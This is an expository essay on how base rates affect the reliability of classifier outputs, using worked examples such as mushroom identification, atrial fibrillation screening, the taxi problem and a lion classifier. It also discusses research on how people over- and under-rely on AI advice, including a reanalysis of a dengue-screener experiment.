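# Judging Automated Identifications by Base Rates: Rare and Common Categories

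## Base rates, classifier scores and plausibility checks

A classifier is a program that assigns an item to a category, such as a photograph to a species, a heart tracing to a diagnosis, or a face to a name. The reviewer, the person who accepts, rejects or acts on the output, often cannot tell from the output alone whether it is wrong. Many reviewers therefore use a plausibility check, which means accepting, doubting or rejecting the output according to how likely its category was beforehand. For example, a doctor in Oslo will hesitate longer over a classifier's diagnosis of malaria than over one of influenza.

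The check rests on sound arithmetic, which an invented example can show. Suppose an app searches 10,000 photographs of mushrooms for one species at a time. Chanterelles, which are edible, appear in 40% of the photographs. Deadly webcaps, which are poisonous and which foragers sometimes mistake for chanterelles, appear in 0.1%. These percentages are base rates. A category's base rate is how common it is in the population the classifier is used on, before anyone examines a particular item. For each species, the app flags 90% of the photographs that show it (the app's sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5% of the photographs that do not (its false positive rate).

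| | Chanterelle | Deadly webcap |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs that show it | 4,000 | 10 |
| Correct flags (90% of these) | 3,600 | 9 |
| Photographs that do not show it | 6,000 | 9,990 |
| Wrong flags (5% of these) | 300 | about 500 |
| All flags | 3,900 | about 509 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 92% | 1.8% |

The last row is the precision, which medicine calls the positive predictive value. It falls from 92% to under 2%, although the app is as good at identifying webcaps as chanterelles, because there are only ten webcaps to find and almost ten thousand other photographs it could mistake for webcaps. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that people often miss this, and that even physicians report a test's sensitivity when asked about its precision.

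Real classifiers show the same drop. *KI-gestützte EKG-Diagnostik* (Haverkamp, Hindricks and Strodthoff, 2026) works through the example of an algorithm that predicts atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, from a normal-seeming electrocardiogram. Its sensitivity is 79% and its false positive rate is 20.5%. In the original study, 8.4% of the hospital patients had the disorder, so 1,000 such patients would yield 254 positive results, 66 of them correct (26%). Among 50-year-olds in general, the base rate is about 0.5%, so 1,000 people would yield 208 positive results, four of them correct (about 2%).

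### Bayes's rule in odds form

Counting items works but is slow. Bayes's rule gives the same answer in one multiplication, provided the probabilities are first turned into odds. The odds of something are the probability that it is so divided by the probability that it is not, so a base rate of 40% is odds of 40 to 60. The rule is then:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the output is when the category is present than when it is absent. For a plain flag, this is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. The mushroom app's ratio is 90% / 5% = 18.

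For a chanterelle flag, the odds before the flag are 40 to 60, and multiplying them by 18 gives 12 to 1, which is a probability of 12/13, or 92%. For a webcap flag, the odds are 1 to 999 before and 18 to 999 after, which is a probability of 18/1,017, or 1.8%. The rule matches the table because correct flags make up sensitivity × base rate of all cases, and wrong flags make up false positive rate × (1 − base rate). Dividing the first product by the second gives the odds that a flag is correct.

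The rule can also be worked backwards to find how strong the evidence for a rare category must be. For a flag to be right half the time, the likelihood ratio must equal the odds against the category. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) tabulates the required ratios for tools that US courts use to predict violent re-arrest before trial. The ratio must be 9 at a base rate of 10%, 19 at 5% and 99 at 1%. For a flag to be right nine times in ten at a 1% base rate, the ratio must be 891. Pollanen puts the ratios of current tools at about 2 to 6. The mushroom app's ratio is 18, so its flags are more often right than wrong only for species that make up more than about one in nineteen photographs.

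Some flags for rare species can still be reliable. The figure of 18 covers every flag the app raises, from photographs that barely crossed the threshold to those that scored far above it. Suppose the app gives its highest scores to 30% of webcap photographs and to only one in 10,000 of the others. If one photograph in a thousand shows a webcap, then among 10,000 photographs the highest scores go to three webcaps and about one other species. A flag with such a score has a likelihood ratio of 3,000 and is right about 75% of the time. A reviewer who rejects every webcap flag because webcaps are rare considers only the odds before the flag and ignores the evidence the score provides.

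In practice, the likelihood ratio can also change with the base rate, although the sensitivity and false positive rate used to calculate it are in principle fixed properties of the test. Habibzadeh (2025), in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, cites a review of 23 meta-analyses, covering 416 studies, in which higher disease prevalence was associated with a higher false positive rate and almost no change in sensitivity.

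One reason to expect such shifts is that an average false positive rate doesn't show which items the classifier gets wrong. Most of the app's false webcap flags might come from a single look-alike, a category that the classifier tends to mistake for the one it named. The false positive rate in a wood would then depend on how much of the look-alike grows there. Where none grows, the probability that a webcap flag is correct would be far higher than 1.8%, however rare webcaps are.

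### What a score can mean

Most classifiers attach a numerical score to each output, often labelled "confidence". This score may not be the probability that the output is correct, but a reviewer who sees "deadly webcap, 90%" will probably read it as a 90% chance that the mushroom is a deadly webcap.

A classifier's score may be the network's raw output. Many neural networks end with a step that turns their internal values into positive numbers adding up to one. These numbers look like probabilities, but nothing in that step ensures that identifications scored at 90% are right nine times in ten. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (Penso, 2025) explains that modern networks tend to be overconfident, more so than the less accurate networks that came before them. A raw score can rank photographs from most to least webcap-like, but using it in Bayes's rule requires knowing how often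 such a score occurs for photographs of webcaps and how often for other photographs.

The score may instead be calibrated, which means, for example, that 80% of the outputs scored 80% are right. Calibration is relative to one distribution of items, and a classifier is unlikely to keep it on another, according to *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025). Often each category is as common in that distribution as in the data the classifier learned from, but these frequencies can be far from those in the field. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that developers of medical classifiers often deliberately train on more evenly balanced classes than a clinic will see. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) examined 30 medical image tasks and found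 that scores became less well calibrated as the frequencies in use moved away from those in training.

Alternatively, someone may have already calibrated the score for the place of use, so that among the photographs received there, nine in ten identifications scored at 90% are correct.

How a reviewer should use a base rate depends on the mixture of photographs for which the score is calibrated. Suppose half the training photographs showed webcaps and the score is calibrated for that mixture. The prior odds were even, so a score of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, amounts to a likelihood ratio of 9. Among the app's real users, the prior odds are 1 to 999, so the odds after the score are 9 to 999 and the chance of a webcap is about 0.9%. The reviewer is therefore right to lower the score sharply. (With any other training mixture, the reviewer must first correct for the training frequencies.) If the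 score is instead calibrated for the place of use, it already accounts for the rarity of webcaps, and the chance of a webcap is 90%. A reviewer who makes the same adjustment in this case counts the rarity twice and wrongly lowers that chance to about 0.9%.

The reviewer cannot tell from the screen which case applies. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) stresses that calibration can be measured only over a set of outputs whose true categories are known, not on a single output. Sometimes there are no training frequencies to correct for, as when a general-purpose model names mushrooms without any training for that task. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) instead uses an "implicit prior", roughly the average probability the model gives each category over a set of sample items. It treats the resulting correction as something to test because the correction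 is not guaranteed to work.

Good calibration also doesn't mean that a classifier can tell categories apart. Flores and colleagues mention a forecast that gives every item the base rate as its score, which is perfectly calibrated but useless. Pollanen proves that rescaling scores without changing their order leaves the likelihood ratio at every cut-off unchanged. Recalibrating the mushroom app would give its users a more accurate probability beside "deadly webcap", but it would not make the app better at distinguishing webcaps from chanterelles.

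### The check and its four outcomes

The simplest plausibility check accepts an output if its category is common in that setting and rejects it if the category is rare. Few people apply it so bluntly. Doctors learn over the years how common each disease is among their own patients, and Habibzadeh gives this as the reason a general practitioner and a cardiologist interpret the same blood test for heart damage differently. Both may be right, since their patients differ.

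An output is true or false, and the reviewer accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible results. The names for them below are those used in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026). The mushroom counts given with them are for a reviewer who accepts every chanterelle flag and rejects every webcap flag.

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Output is true | Correct adherence: 3,600 chanterelles | Detrimental override: 9 webcaps |
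| Output is false | Detrimental adherence: 300 false chanterelles | Corrective override: about 500 false webcaps |

The blunt rule is right for 93% of the flags, compared with 82% for accepting everything. But it reduces the number of webcaps that anyone hears about from nine to none, which makes the app useless for that species. It also accepts all 300 false chanterelles. If one of them is really a webcap, the app has made the most dangerous mistake it can make, and the reviewer accepts it because chanterelles are common.

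Research on how people use AI advice calls accepting incorrect advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance, definitions that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) repeats. A plausibility check tends to produce over-reliance with common categories and under-reliance with rare ones.

The reviewer acts as a second detector, looking for the classifier's errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes human monitoring as a signal detection task in which people search for cues that something is wrong. The reviewer therefore also has a sensitivity and a false positive rate, and an experiment by Mishra and colleagues lets us estimate both. In it, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. They worked from photographs and specifications without base rates, so this was not a plausibility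 check, but we can calculate the same two rates. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials (correct advice in 20.8% and incorrect advice in 9.7%), so about two in three overrides made things worse. They caught 39% of the errors and rejected 28% of the correct advice, a likelihood ratio of only 1.4. A reviewer needs a good reason to overrule a classifier that is usually right, and a low base rate is a good reason only when the output's own evidence is too weak to outweigh it.

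Counting outcomes can be unfair to the reviewer, though. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object to grading people by whether the advice they followed turned out to be correct. Two loan applications may be identical in every recorded respect, so that no policy could have treated them differently, yet one borrower repays and the other defaults. Fok and Weld propose grading the strategy instead, by whether it was reasonable to expect the AI to do better than the human in that case. By that standard, a reviewer who disbelieved the nine true webcap flags may have done nothing wrong if nothing distinguished them from the 500 false ones. That defence fails if the app displayed a score that did distinguish them.

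### Believing an output and acting on it

The blunt rule confuses whether the output is credible with what to do about it. Base rates and likelihood ratios address only credibility. A mushroom flagged as a webcap has only a 1.8% chance of being one, so a forager has good grounds to think it is something else, but should still not eat it. A chanterelle flag is right 92% of the time, but being wrong about one mushroom in thirteen is still too risky to justify eating it. The decision threshold is the probability above which a given action is worth taking, and it depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

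Rejecting an output can therefore mean "this is probably false" or "nobody needs to do anything", and a reviewer with only an accept button and a reject button cannot indicate which. In the heart example, a positive result is probably false but still needs follow-up. A 50-year-old with a positive result has about a 2% chance of atrial fibrillation, and Haverkamp and colleagues insist that such a result is not a diagnosis. Guidelines require a recording of the arrhythmia before a doctor prescribes anticoagulants for it. But 2% is also nearly four times the base rate, and they recommend a longer recording, with an event recorder or a wearable device, to check for the arrhythmia.

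## Reasoning problems: a witness or a classifier names something rare

Since the early 1970s, psychologists have tested whether people combine a base rate with a fallible report in the way Bayes's rule requires. Their best-known test is the taxi problem, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1972. *Evidential Impact of Base Rates* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) gives this version. A cab is involved in a hit-and-run accident at night. In the city, 85% of cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness says the cab was blue. The court tests the witness under the same conditions and finds that they name each colour correctly 80% of the time and name the wrong colour 20% of the time. How probable is it that the cab was blue?

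Before the witness's report, the odds that the cab was blue are 15 to 85. The likelihood ratio is 80/20 = 4, so the odds after the report are 60 to 85, a probability of 41%. Counting cabs gives the same result. Out of 100 cabs, the witness would call 12 of the 15 blue ones blue, but also 17 of the 85 green ones, so the cab was still more likely green. Most people think it was more likely blue, and Tversky and Kahneman reported that the median and most common answers were both 80%.

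The witness is right in 80% of all reports, but less often in reports of "blue". Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, spells out the tempting argument for answering 80%, which is that the witness's identifications are right 80% of the time, so this one has an 80% chance of being right. Out of 100 cabs, the witness would identify about 80 correctly, of which 68 are green and 12 are blue. But they would be right in 68 of 71 reports of "green" (96%) and only 12 of 29 reports of "blue". A single accuracy figure for a classifier can hide the same gap between its common and rare labels.

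Bar-Hillel gave the problem, with the colours exchanged, mainly to applicants sitting the entrance exams of the Hebrew University in Jerusalem. 36% of them answered 80%, and only about 10% came near 41%. Earlier experimenters had put the witness before the base rate, asked for the chance that the witness was wrong, and replaced the numbers with phrases such as "most of the cabs". The typical answer was still based on the witness's accuracy alone. In one of those experiments, Lyon and Slovic offered participants written arguments about which information mattered. Half chose the argument that only the witness's accuracy mattered, although the correct argument was on the list. Bar-Hillel concludes that people can combine two uncertain pieces of information, but leave out the base rate because they think it is irrelevant.

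### The lion classifier

Mike and Hazzan (2022), in *Base rate neglect in computer science education*, replaced the witness with a classifier. They questioned 98 people taking introductory machine-learning courses: 51 undergraduates in computing and engineering subjects, 26 high-school computer science teachers, and 21 researchers in the social sciences and digital humanities. In the question, an algorithm recognises every photo of a lion but also labels 5% of photos of other animals as lions. It runs on a dataset in which one photo in 1,000 shows a lion. Participants had to say how likely a photo labelled "lion" was to show a lion, choosing from six percentages and "not enough data".

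Out of 1,000 photos, the algorithm labels one real lion and about 50 other animals as lions, so a photo labeled as a lion has about a 2% chance of showing one. Only 39% of the participants chose this answer. The most common wrong answer, chosen by 32%, was 95%, which is 100% minus the false positive rate, or the share of non-lion photos that the algorithm classifies correctly. Thirteen of the 21 researchers were right, compared with 20 of the 51 undergraduates and five of the 26 teachers.

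Mike and Hazzan modelled their question on one that Casscells and colleagues put to 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard in 1978. Respondents had to estimate the chance that a person who tested positive had a disease, given that it affects one person in 1,000 and the test has a 5% false positive rate. Eleven of the 60 (18%) gave the right answer, 2%. Almost half said 95%, and the average answer was 56%.

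The machine-learning students did about twice as well, and Mike and Hazzan suggest two reasons. The students chose from a list of options, so they could consider the right answer or guess it, whereas the doctors had to produce a number. The students also probably knew more probability theory, since over half of those who answered correctly justified their choice with Bayes's rule. The wording also differed. Casscells and colleagues didn't give the test's sensitivity, so the doctors had to assume that it caught every case, whereas the lion question included this information. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that people reason better about classifiers than about medical tests.

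A plausibility check would have helped in both problems. The people who answered 95% were ready to believe almost any lion label, even though the collection had hardly any lions.

### When people do use base rates

The same experiments show that people use base rates correctly when they have no other evidence. When the taxi problem leaves out the witness, almost everyone answers 15%, the base rate.

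People's answers also depend on the kind of base rate. Tversky and Kahneman describe a version in which the two companies are equal in size but green cabs account for 85% of accidents. The correct answer is still 41%, but the median answer drops from 80% to 60%. Their explanation is that the accident rate suggests a cause (the green company's drivers must be reckless), whereas the number of cabs on the road suggests nothing about any particular cab. People also use the base rate more when the evidence about the case is vague. Bar-Hillel replaced the witness with a report that the cab had an intercom, which is more common in one company's cabs than the other's, and the median answer was 48%. A classifier's label is more like the witness than the intercom, since it gives the answer directly.

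According to Tversky and Kahneman, people also give a base rate more weight when they judge many cases that share it than when they treat each case as a special problem. Reviewers who work through hundreds of outputs a day are in the first situation, so they may neglect base rates less than the taxi problem suggests.

Stating the problem in natural frequencies, or counts of cases instead of percentages, can also help. Cosmides and Tooby rewrote the Harvard question this way, turning the 5% false positive rate into 50 positive results among 1,000 healthy people, and 56% of their participants answered correctly. In their second round, Mike and Hazzan gave 153 people both the lion question and a question about diseased tomato plants that had the same answer but used counts. Of these people, 58% answered the tomato question correctly and 50% the lion question, a modest difference that was not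 statistically significant in any of the three groups. The undergraduates did much better on the lion question than those in the first round (62% against 39%). Mike and Hazzan attribute this to the students having the tomato question as well, but the two rounds tested different students. Only about a quarter of the teachers got either question right.

Older research found that people gave new evidence too little weight, the opposite of the error people make in the taxi problem. *Conservatism in human information processing* (Edwards, 2013), a chapter written in 1968, reviews experiments that compared people's changes of opinion with Bayes's rule. In a typical one, the experimenter draws chips from one of two bags and people judge which bag it is. Suppose one bag is 70% red and 30% blue, the other is the reverse, and twelve draws give eight red chips and four blue. The four extra red chips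 each multiply the odds by 7/3, so the mostly red bag is about 97% likely. People in such experiments change their opinions in the right direction but not far enough, which Edwards calls conservatism.

In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025) offer a way to reconcile these results. They propose that people know which way evidence points but are unsure how much to change their beliefs, so they overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. They found this pattern in experiments and in betting and financial markets. It fits the chips and the taxi, since twelve draws can multiply the odds by 30 and the witness multiplies them by only 4. It fits the lion question less well, because a third of the students overreacted to a lion label even though its likelihood ratio of 20 makes it fairly strong evidence.

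People sometimes favour the rare category even after learning the base rates from experience. Don, Worthy and Livesey (2021), in *Hearing hooves, thinking zebras*, review the inverse base-rate effect, which Medin and Edelson reported in 1988. Participants play a doctor and learn from a series of patients. Patients with headache and nausea always have one disease, and those with headache and fever always have another. The nausea disease is three times as common. Participants then see a patient with nausea and fever but no headache. Each symptom has perfectly predicted its own disease, so the common disease is the better guess, yet most people choose the rare one.

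People who ignored base rates would split evenly. The same participants do use base rates for a patient who has only a headache, and mostly choose the common disease. That result also counts against the simplest explanation, that rare things are more memorable. A more promising explanation is that people already associate headache with the common disease, so they learn the rare one by attending mostly to fever, which sets it apart, and fever later outweighs nausea. Sceptics quoted in the review dismiss the effect as the behaviour of "puzzled participants" in a contrived task, but Don and colleagues argue that ordinary learning processes produce it. If they are right, a reviewer who has learned to recognise a rare category by one striking feature may be too ready to accept that category when the feature appears alongside evidence against it.

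### Would the witness still be right 80% of the time?

Michael Birnbaum, a psychologist, argued in *Base Rates in Bayesian Inference* (1983) that the standard answer to the taxi problem wrongly treats the witness's error rates as fixed. A witness's errors depend partly on how blue a cab has to look before they say "blue". Someone who knows that blue cabs are rare may require a cab to look bluer, and will then miss more blue cabs but mislabel fewer green ones. If the court tested the witness with equal numbers of each colour, the 80% accuracy it measured may not apply on the street.

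The size of the effect depends on how readily the witness says "blue". The table below uses the standard model from signal detection theory, in which the impressions left by blue and green cabs form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The witness says "blue" when an impression falls above a cut-off. The court's results fix the distance between the curves, and only the cut-off changes from row to row.

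| What the witness does on the street | Blue cabs called blue | Green cabs called blue | Chance that a report of "blue" is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the cut-off from the test | 80% | 20% | 41% |
| Says "blue" as often as blue cabs occur | 59% | 7% | 59% |
| Makes the fewest errors overall | 43% | 3% | 71% |
| Is strict enough to justify the usual answer | 29% | 1.3% | 80% |

Birnbaum's objection can therefore change the answer substantially. A witness who minimises errors has already taken the rarity of blue cabs into account. Applying the court's figures to their report counts that rarity twice, giving a 41% probability that the cab was blue when the correct figure is 71%.

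But the objection does not justify an answer of 80%. Tversky and Kahneman specify that the court tested the witness in the same circumstances as on the night of the accident. If those circumstances include the mixture of cabs, the measured error rates already reflect any caution about saying "blue", and 41% is still correct. An answer of 80% would be correct only if the witness missed about seven blue cabs in ten, and nothing suggests that participants imagined such a cautious witness. Bar-Hillel also reports that people still matched the witness's accuracy when the witness named the common colour. For those reports, the correct answer is between 89% and 96% in every row of the table, so a theory about cautious witnesses cannot explain why people answer 80% in both cases.

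The objection matters less for the lion classifier, because a fixed algorithm applies the same cut-off to every photo however rare lions are, and Mike and Hazzan state its false positive rate. It matters more when an engineer resets the cut-off for a new setting, or when the detector is a person, since people who search medical images also change their criteria when disease is rare.

### Hume, Price and the lottery

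People rightly believe reports of very improbable events every day, even though the arithmetic so far has made such reports hard to believe. Two eighteenth-century philosophers disagreed about why. In his 1748 essay on miracles, David Hume argued that the more unusual an event is, the less weight testimony for it carries. He quoted a Roman proverb about a story too incredible to accept even from Cato, who was famous for his honesty. Richard Price, a Welsh minister and mathematician, replied in 1767. Earman's *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000) reprints both texts and works through the mathematics.

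Price imagines a newspaper that mostly reports uncommon events, such as a woman giving birth to triplets or a man being killed by lightning, and is right two times in three. By Hume's principle, a reader should reject each report, because false newspaper reports are more common than triplets. Out of nine reports, the reader would then reject six true ones.

The argument is valid only because Price uses "right two times in three" to describe the newspaper's record on uncommon events, so the figure is a precision and already takes their rarity into account. Price admits that the point is "so plainly true as to be trifling". People who answer 80% in the taxi problem also treat the witness's figure as a precision, but the court measured how often the witness recognises each colour. If it had instead collected the witness's reports of "blue" from that street and found 80% of them correct, 80%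 would be the right answer.

Price's lottery example is harder to dismiss. A newspaper prints the winning number of a large lottery. The odds against that number were far greater than the odds against a misprint, yet everyone believes the report. Earman gives an analysis that goes back to Laplace. Suppose there are 1,000 tickets and the witness who announces the winner is wrong one time in ten. Number 79 wins with probability 1/1,000, and the witness then reports it correctly with probability 0.9. If another number wins, the witness errs with probability 0.1, and the error is equally likely to be any of the 999 false numbers, so it is 79 with probability 1/999. The probability of a true report of 79 is therefore 0.9/1,000, and that of a false one is 0.1/1,000. The report is 90% likely to be true, and it would be just as credible with a million tickets, because adding tickets reduces the chance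 that 79 wins and the chance that it is reported by mistake by the same factor.

Price wrongly extended this reasoning to cases with only two possible reports. Suppose a witness who is right nine times in ten reports that someone drew a black ball, in the dark, from a heap of 99 white balls and one black. Price claimed that the odds are nine to one that the report is true. But every mistake about a white ball produces a report of "black". In 100 draws there would be 0.9 true reports of black on average and 9.9 false ones, so the report is only 8% likely to be true, and Hume's principle works in this case. Earman calculates that with one special ball in 1,000, the probability falls to 1 in 112. Hume's defenders, including Millican (2013) in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, dispute Earman's account of what Hume meant, but the arithmetic holds on either reading.

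Price saw that some lottery reports do deserve suspicion. People would believe that number 1500 was drawn first but hesitate over number 1, although both are equally likely, because someone might invent the more striking result. McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, gives a similar case with numbers. A fair lottery has 100 tickets, and the woman who announces the winner tells the truth about 75% of the time. Her brother owns ticket 1 and has threatened her, so when another ticket wins and she misreports it, she names his ticket 40% of the time. Although tickets 1 and 2 have the same base rate, the chance that the announced ticket won is about 8% if she names ticket 1 and about 83% if she names ticket 2.

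McGrew argues against Robert Fogelin, who defends a "reverse method" of judging testimony, in which a story that is improbable enough is reason to disbelieve the witness. This method applies the plausibility check to people. McGrew replies that improbability alone is no reason for distrust, because any story becomes improbable when told in enough detail. Meeting a neighbour called June walking a collie called Daisy is unlikely on any given day, but so is meeting any other particular owner and dog. June walking an elephant is different, because an elephant is much less likely than the other things a person might report from a walk. A report of an elephant should lower trust in the speaker, though it also makes an elephant more likely than it was before.

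Agreement between witnesses can make even an improbable report likely to be true. If a second, independent witness with the same accuracy also says the cab was blue, the odds rise fourfold again and the probability goes from 41% to 74%. Agreement between two independent classifiers like the one in the lion question would raise the probability of a lion from 2% to about 29%. Piccione and Rubinstein argue in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals* that people fail to see that two weak signals of a rare event can together be strong evidence. The signals must be independent, though, and two classifiers trained on the same photographs will probably make many of the same mistakes.

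### Many categories and one look-alike

A classifier that can answer only "lion" or "not lion" resembles the witness to the black ball. One that chooses among many animals may be closer to the lottery. Suppose that lions appear in 0.1% of photos and that a classifier labels 80% of the photos of each animal correctly. Out of 100,000 photos, 100 show lions, and it labels 80 of them correctly. It also mislabels 19,980 photos of other animals, and the reliability of its lion labels depends on how many of those it labels "lion".

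| Categories | Other photos labelled "lion" | Wrong lion labels | Share of lion labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 19,980 | 0.4% |
| 100, errors spread evenly | 0.2% | about 202 | 28% |
| 1,000, errors spread evenly | 0.02% | about 20 | 80% |

The base rate and the sensitivity are the same in each row. With two categories, every misidentified photo of another animal is labeled a lion. With 100, the errors are spread across 99 wrong labels, so the likelihood ratio of a lion label rises from 4 to about 400. The result is still below 80% because lions are rarer than the average category, which makes up 1% of the photos. With 1,000 categories, the average is 0.1%, and the label is as reliable as the report of a lottery number.

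Real errors are seldom spread so evenly. Suppose that the classifier with 100 categories labels 10% of photos of large tan dogs as lions, but makes this mistake with only one in 10,000 photos of other animals. In a collection without such dogs, it produces 80 correct lion labels and about ten wrong ones, so 89% are correct. In a collection where one photo in ten shows a large tan dog, it produces the same 80 correct labels, but it also labels 1,000 dogs and about nine other animals as lions. Only 7% of its lion labels are then correct, although lions are as common as in the first collection.

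A reviewer who knows only that lions are rare would treat the labels from both collections alike. A reviewer who also knows about the dogs can check how common they are in the collection and look for signs of a dog in the photo. If the reviewer can rule out a dog with certainty, that excludes the 1,000 dogs mislabeled as lions. Of the remaining 89 labels, 80 are correct, so the chance that the photo shows a lion rises from 7% to 90%.

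## An experiment with a disease screener that names dengue too often

People answering the taxi and lion problems made one judgement from a short paragraph, but reviewers often see hundreds of outputs from the same classifier, and its tendencies can change how they treat each one. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (November 2025), Nick von Felten and three colleagues tested how people respond to a medical classifier that names a rare disease far too often.

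The 46 participants were UK adults who rated their medical expertise at 2.9 out of 7 on average. They judged whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue, a tropical viral disease whose early symptoms resemble those of influenza. The researchers told participants that a company was testing two screening tools in Europe, and described the base rates in words. They called the cold the most prevalent human disease, influenza common, and dengue "very rare", with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe.

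In each trial, participants saw a patient's symptoms from a list of ten and chose a disease. The tool then gave its diagnosis, and they could change their answer. Each participant did 60 trials with each tool, 120 in all. They received no feedback on which diagnoses were right.

Both tools used the same type of model and about 107,000 invented training cases. One model learned from equal numbers of cases of each disease. The other learned from 95,979 cases of dengue (about 90%) and 10,862 cases of influenza and colds (about 5% each). This unevenness is called class imbalance. A real tool could have the same imbalance if its developers collected their data during a dengue outbreak.

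The unbalanced model was right for 95.0% of its training cases, but answering "dengue" every time would have scored 90%. On test patients with equal numbers of each disease, it was right for 73.2%, compared with 81.9% for the balanced model. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) lists performance assessment among the stages of deployment where a change in prevalence needs particular care, along with recalibrating scores and turning them into decisions.

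### What the participants did

The researchers used two measures of reliance that Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) also defines them. Relative AI reliance is the share of trials with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the participant switched to the right answer. Relative self-reliance is the share of trials with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the participant kept the right answer. Someone who always followed the tool would score 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second.

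Trials in which the participant and the tool agreed count towards neither measure, because agreement doesn't show whether the advice had any influence. The researchers therefore needed participants to give a first answer before seeing the advice. Of the 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 used a stepwise procedure like this, although the field has not settled on one set of measures.

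| | Balanced model | Unbalanced model |
|---|---|---|
| Uptake of correct advice | .55 | .12 |
| Retention of correct first answers | .58 | .75 |
| Participants above one third on both measures | 20 | 0 |
| Above one third on retention only | 7 | 39 |
| Above one third on uptake only | 11 | 0 |
| Below one third on both | 0 | 6 |

The researchers treat one third as chance. Their published groups exclude eight participants for the balanced model and one for the unbalanced model. The fall in uptake was large and consistent, and the rise in retention was moderate. With the unbalanced tool, participants thus kept more of their correct answers but almost never let it correct their mistakes.

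The unbalanced tool's advice nevertheless made participants choose dengue more often. The researchers report that class imbalance doubled the odds of a dengue answer after advice, but this figure compares the effects of the two tools. The balanced tool's advice multiplied the odds of choosing dengue over a cold by 0.79, and the unbalanced tool's advice multiplied them by twice that, or about 1.6. The published odds ratios imply that dengue answers started at roughly 25%, then fell to 22% after the balanced tool's advice and rose to 34% after the unbalanced tool's.

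As the trials with the unbalanced tool went on, participants also chose dengue more often in their first answers, before seeing the tool's advice, while with the balanced tool they chose it less often. Von Felten and colleagues conclude that a biased tool can amplify base-rate neglect over time. They added this trend analysis after registering their plans and label its results exploratory, whereas the results on uptake and retention confirmed predictions made in advance.

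### Did they notice an error or reject a rare disease?

The researchers suggest that participants noticed the tool's systematic error and stopped relying on it. People often lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it fail, and may then ignore its good advice too. But the participants had been told that dengue was very rare in Europe, so they might instead have used a plausibility check, rejecting dengue whenever the tool named it.

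The two explanations overlap, because participants had few ways to notice the error without feedback. They could see that the symptoms fitted another disease, or that the tool named dengue too often to be believable. Noticing the second requires knowing that dengue is rare. The explanations differ only in whether participants judged each dengue diagnosis implausible or came to distrust the tool as a whole.

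Separating uptake by the disease the tool named would help to show whether participants distrusted the whole tool or checked whether each diagnosis was plausible. Distrust should also reduce uptake of correct advice about colds and influenza, whereas a plausibility check should not. Suppose participants rejected all dengue advice and took up other correct advice at the balanced tool's rate of .55. An overall uptake of .12 would then require nearly four in five of the relevant trials to involve dengue. When uptake fell would also help, since a plausibility check can operate from the first trial but distrust takes time to build. The data are public, so both comparisons are possible without new participants.

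A new experiment could use a tool that names colds too often, and so makes a systematic error without naming anything implausible. If uptake fell as far as it did with the dengue screener, that would favour the first explanation.

Some of the existing results fit neither explanation well. With the balanced tool, participants took up correct advice 55% of the time and abandoned correct answers for wrong ones 42% of the time. With the unbalanced tool, the figures were 12% and 25%. General distrust could explain why both figures were lower, but not why bad advice became more persuasive than good advice. And people who dismissed dengue as too rare would not be expected to suggest it more and more often themselves, as participants did.

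Perhaps they were learning from the tool. If a screener keeps diagnosing dengue, a user might reasonably wonder whether there is an outbreak, or start to associate certain symptoms with the disease. Without feedback, the user cannot tell an outbreak from a badly trained tool.

### How common was dengue in the trials?

For each tool, the researchers randomly chose 30 correct and 30 incorrect predictions, so the advice was right exactly half the time. Any difference in behaviour therefore cannot be due to one tool making more errors than the other. But this selection also made both tools look much less accurate than they were, which gave anyone who could diagnose more than half the patients unaided good reason to stick with their own diagnoses.

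The number of patients who really had dengue also matters. The invented cases came from a dataset with 100,000 patients per disease, so its mix of diseases did not match the base rates that participants read about. Von Felten and colleagues write that the balanced trials had an even mix of diseases and the unbalanced trials "clearly over-sampled" dengue. "Over-sampled" could describe either the patients or the tool's diagnoses, and the appendix they refer readers to has no count of the true diseases.

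We can roughly reconstruct what the participants saw. Suppose the trials came from the test set, and take 300 of its patients, 100 with each disease. At 73.2% accuracy, the unbalanced model diagnoses about 220 correctly and 80 wrongly. Because it leans heavily towards dengue, assume it recognises all 100 dengue patients and all 80 errors are other patients whom it labels "dengue". The trials used 30 correct predictions and 30 errors. Since 100 of the 220 correctly diagnosed patients have dengue, about 14 of the 30 correct predictions would be dengue patients, and none of the errors would be. The participants would then have seen about 14 true dengue patients in 60 and about 44 dengue diagnoses. If the trials came from the model's training data instead, the same reasoning gives about 28 true dengue patients.

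Either way, dengue was far from very rare. Selecting the trials would also have made the dengue diagnoses less reliable. In the reconstructed test set, 100 of 180 are correct (56%), compared with only about 14 of 44 (31%) in the trials.

This mismatch doesn't undermine the basic finding, since the same people treated the two tools very differently, but it does weaken the conclusion that they relied on the unbalanced tool inappropriately. A participant who believed the researchers and rejected every dengue diagnosis would be marked wrong for each patient who had the disease, even though rejecting them all would almost always have been right in the Europe that the instructions described.

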